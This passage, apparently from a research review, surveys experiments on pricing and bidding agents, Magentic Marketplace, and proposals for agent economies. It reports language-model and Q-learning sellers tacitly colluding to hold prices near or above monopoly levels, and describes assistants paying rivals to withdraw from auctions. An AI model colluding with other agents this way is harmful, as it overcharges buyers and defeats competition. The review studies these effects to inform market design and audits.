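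Results with a newer model also weaken the finding that differences between sellers break collusion. With GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged an average of $2.31, which is above the monopoly price, so both would have earned more by charging less. The average fell to $2.00 when a patient seller faced a short-sighted one and to $2.09 when sellers had unequal access to data, but neither was below the monopoly level. Telling the models to avoid collusion brought prices down to about $1.04 in most pairings, barely above the cost of $1. Keppo and colleagues caution that companies have little reason to add such an instruction and that regulators could hardly check whether they had.

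The models in these experiments are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and even GPT-5.2 is a year old. The GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 results show that high prices persisted beyond the first generation of models, but those results don't show how current models would price or bid.

### Meeting the same partner again

A marketplace often decides which agents deal with one another. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested whether this choice affects prices. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis for the main experiment, in which four agents sold in pairs for 8,000 rounds. The agents either kept the same partner or got a new random one at intervals. Each agent included a small language model, but a Q-learning table in effect set its price.

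Keeping the same partner raised average profits over training by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. The effect appeared in all twenty pairs of runs. Because the Q-learning table set the prices, this result provides little evidence about language models, but it supports the earlier expectation that bidders will find it harder to keep bids low on an exchange where their rivals keep changing.

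In half of the runs, agents could not see their rival's prices, so they could not notice or punish a price cut. Under the simple model above, prices should have been competitive, but agents that kept their partners settled at an average price of 1.66 and the others at 1.58, and the difference in profits lasted to the end of training. When agents could see each other's prices, the final difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Arslan and colleagues think spontaneous coupling may be the cause, but only some of the predictions they made to test this came true. An audit that checks only for punishment would miss these prices, but one that checks for missed profits would catch most of them, because an agent that kept its partner could usually have raised its profit immediately by cutting its price.

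In a separate exploratory test, Arslan and colleagues had language models set prices and matched some of them with a new partner every round. When the prompt left out the rival's price, keeping the same partner raised the profits of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters by 38% and 55% of the gap, mostly because the re-paired models charged much less. The smaller model's result held up in a repeat. Two other models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, priced near the monopoly level whether or not their partners changed, so rematching agents would not reliably protect buyers.

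An agent's past may also affect how it behaves with a new partner. Luo and colleagues report that language-model sellers with more collusion in their history tended to return to high prices, even after a rival exploited them.

### Markets where agents search and negotiate

In the experiments so far, each agent only had to choose a number. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents handle a whole purchase. Assistant agents look for a restaurant or contractor for customers, and service agents answer for the businesses. They can search, exchange messages, propose an order at a price, and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models.

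An order is successful only if it meets all of the customer's requirements. If the dishes a customer wants cost $10 on average, the researchers value a successful order at $20. A restaurant that charges $9 and has the required outdoor seating leaves the customer $11 better off, while one that charges $8 without the seating leaves the customer $8 worse off. Total consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

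When the market gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary text search, the commercial models still did better than a rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, because they could ask about other requirements. But increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered welfare by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

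All of the models also favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. This undermines price competition, because a business gains little from a lower price if a faster rival has already won the customer. An advertising exchange avoids the problem by collecting bids until a deadline and then comparing them. A marketplace could likewise hold proposals and show them together, although an assistant might still favour the one it reads first.

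Bansal and colleagues measured how well agents find and choose offers, not whether businesses learn to keep prices high over many sales. Their results therefore complement the pricing experiments but can't confirm that those findings hold in a larger market.

### Proposals for agent economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) looks further ahead and reports no experiments. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked markets where AI agents trade with one another. They say the main design choice is how easily events in these markets can affect the human economy. They expect that without deliberate planning, agent markets will arise anyway and have few barriers separating them from the human economy.

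Tomašev and colleagues base their warning on financial markets, where automated trading is thought to have turned a disturbance into the "flash crash" of 2010. To limit such spillovers, they suggest that agents could trade in their own currency, with supervised exchange into ordinary money. They also propose auctions to divide resources fairly, markets that direct agents towards shared social goals, and verifiable credentials that help agents decide whom to trust. The chaotic autobidding examples support the worry that fast programs can make a market unstable, but nobody has shown that a separate currency would contain the damage.

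One of their examples resembles Ada's scheme. Two travellers' assistants want the same room for the same dates, and one pays the other to give way. Suppose the travellers value the room at $200 and $150. An ordinary auction would bring the hotel about $150. If the first assistant pays the second $10 to withdraw, both travellers do better, and the hotel gets only its minimum price. So a market that lets agents compensate one another for concessions also gives them a way to avoid competing.

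Tomašev and colleagues also expect agents to negotiate so often and so fast that their users can't follow. They cite early evidence that more capable assistants get better deals for their users, so people with weaker assistants could lose out over many small transactions. An auction with a simple best bid would offer some protection. A weak assistant that knows what a room is worth to its user can bid that amount in a second-price auction, whereas in a negotiation it may reveal too much or give in too early.

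### Which auction results carry over

Feedback matters in every kind of market, but its effect depends on the kind of agent. Bichler and colleagues ran tournaments among seven standard learning algorithms. When both learners could work out what each price would have earned, they reached the competitive level within 10,000 rounds, while learners that saw only their own profits took a median of 600,000. Seeing the highest rival bid had a similar effect on Q-learners in first-price auctions. Showing language models a rival's prices often has the opposite effect, because they can use the price history to keep prices up. The operator of a marketplace would need to know what kind of agents it has before deciding how much to disclose.

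The effect of foresight also carries over to wider markets. Patient language models kept prices high, while short-sighted ones did not. Similarly, patient Q-learners raised less revenue for the seller in Rawat's auctions. Variety among the agents also helps, though the GPT-5-mini results suggest that it may help less as models improve.

The theorems are harder to apply to wider markets. The convergence proofs assume that the same item sells repeatedly, that each bidder has a fixed value or draws one from a fixed distribution, and that a program can compare bids by what each would have earned. A customer in Microsoft's marketplace buys once, wants a combination of dishes that nobody else wants, and never learns what a restaurant would have charged if the customer had sent a different message. The best fixed bid in hindsight has no clear meaning there, so proofs and audits based on regret do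 not apply directly. To audit a negotiating agent, a regulator would first have to estimate which other offers the agent's counterpart would have accepted.
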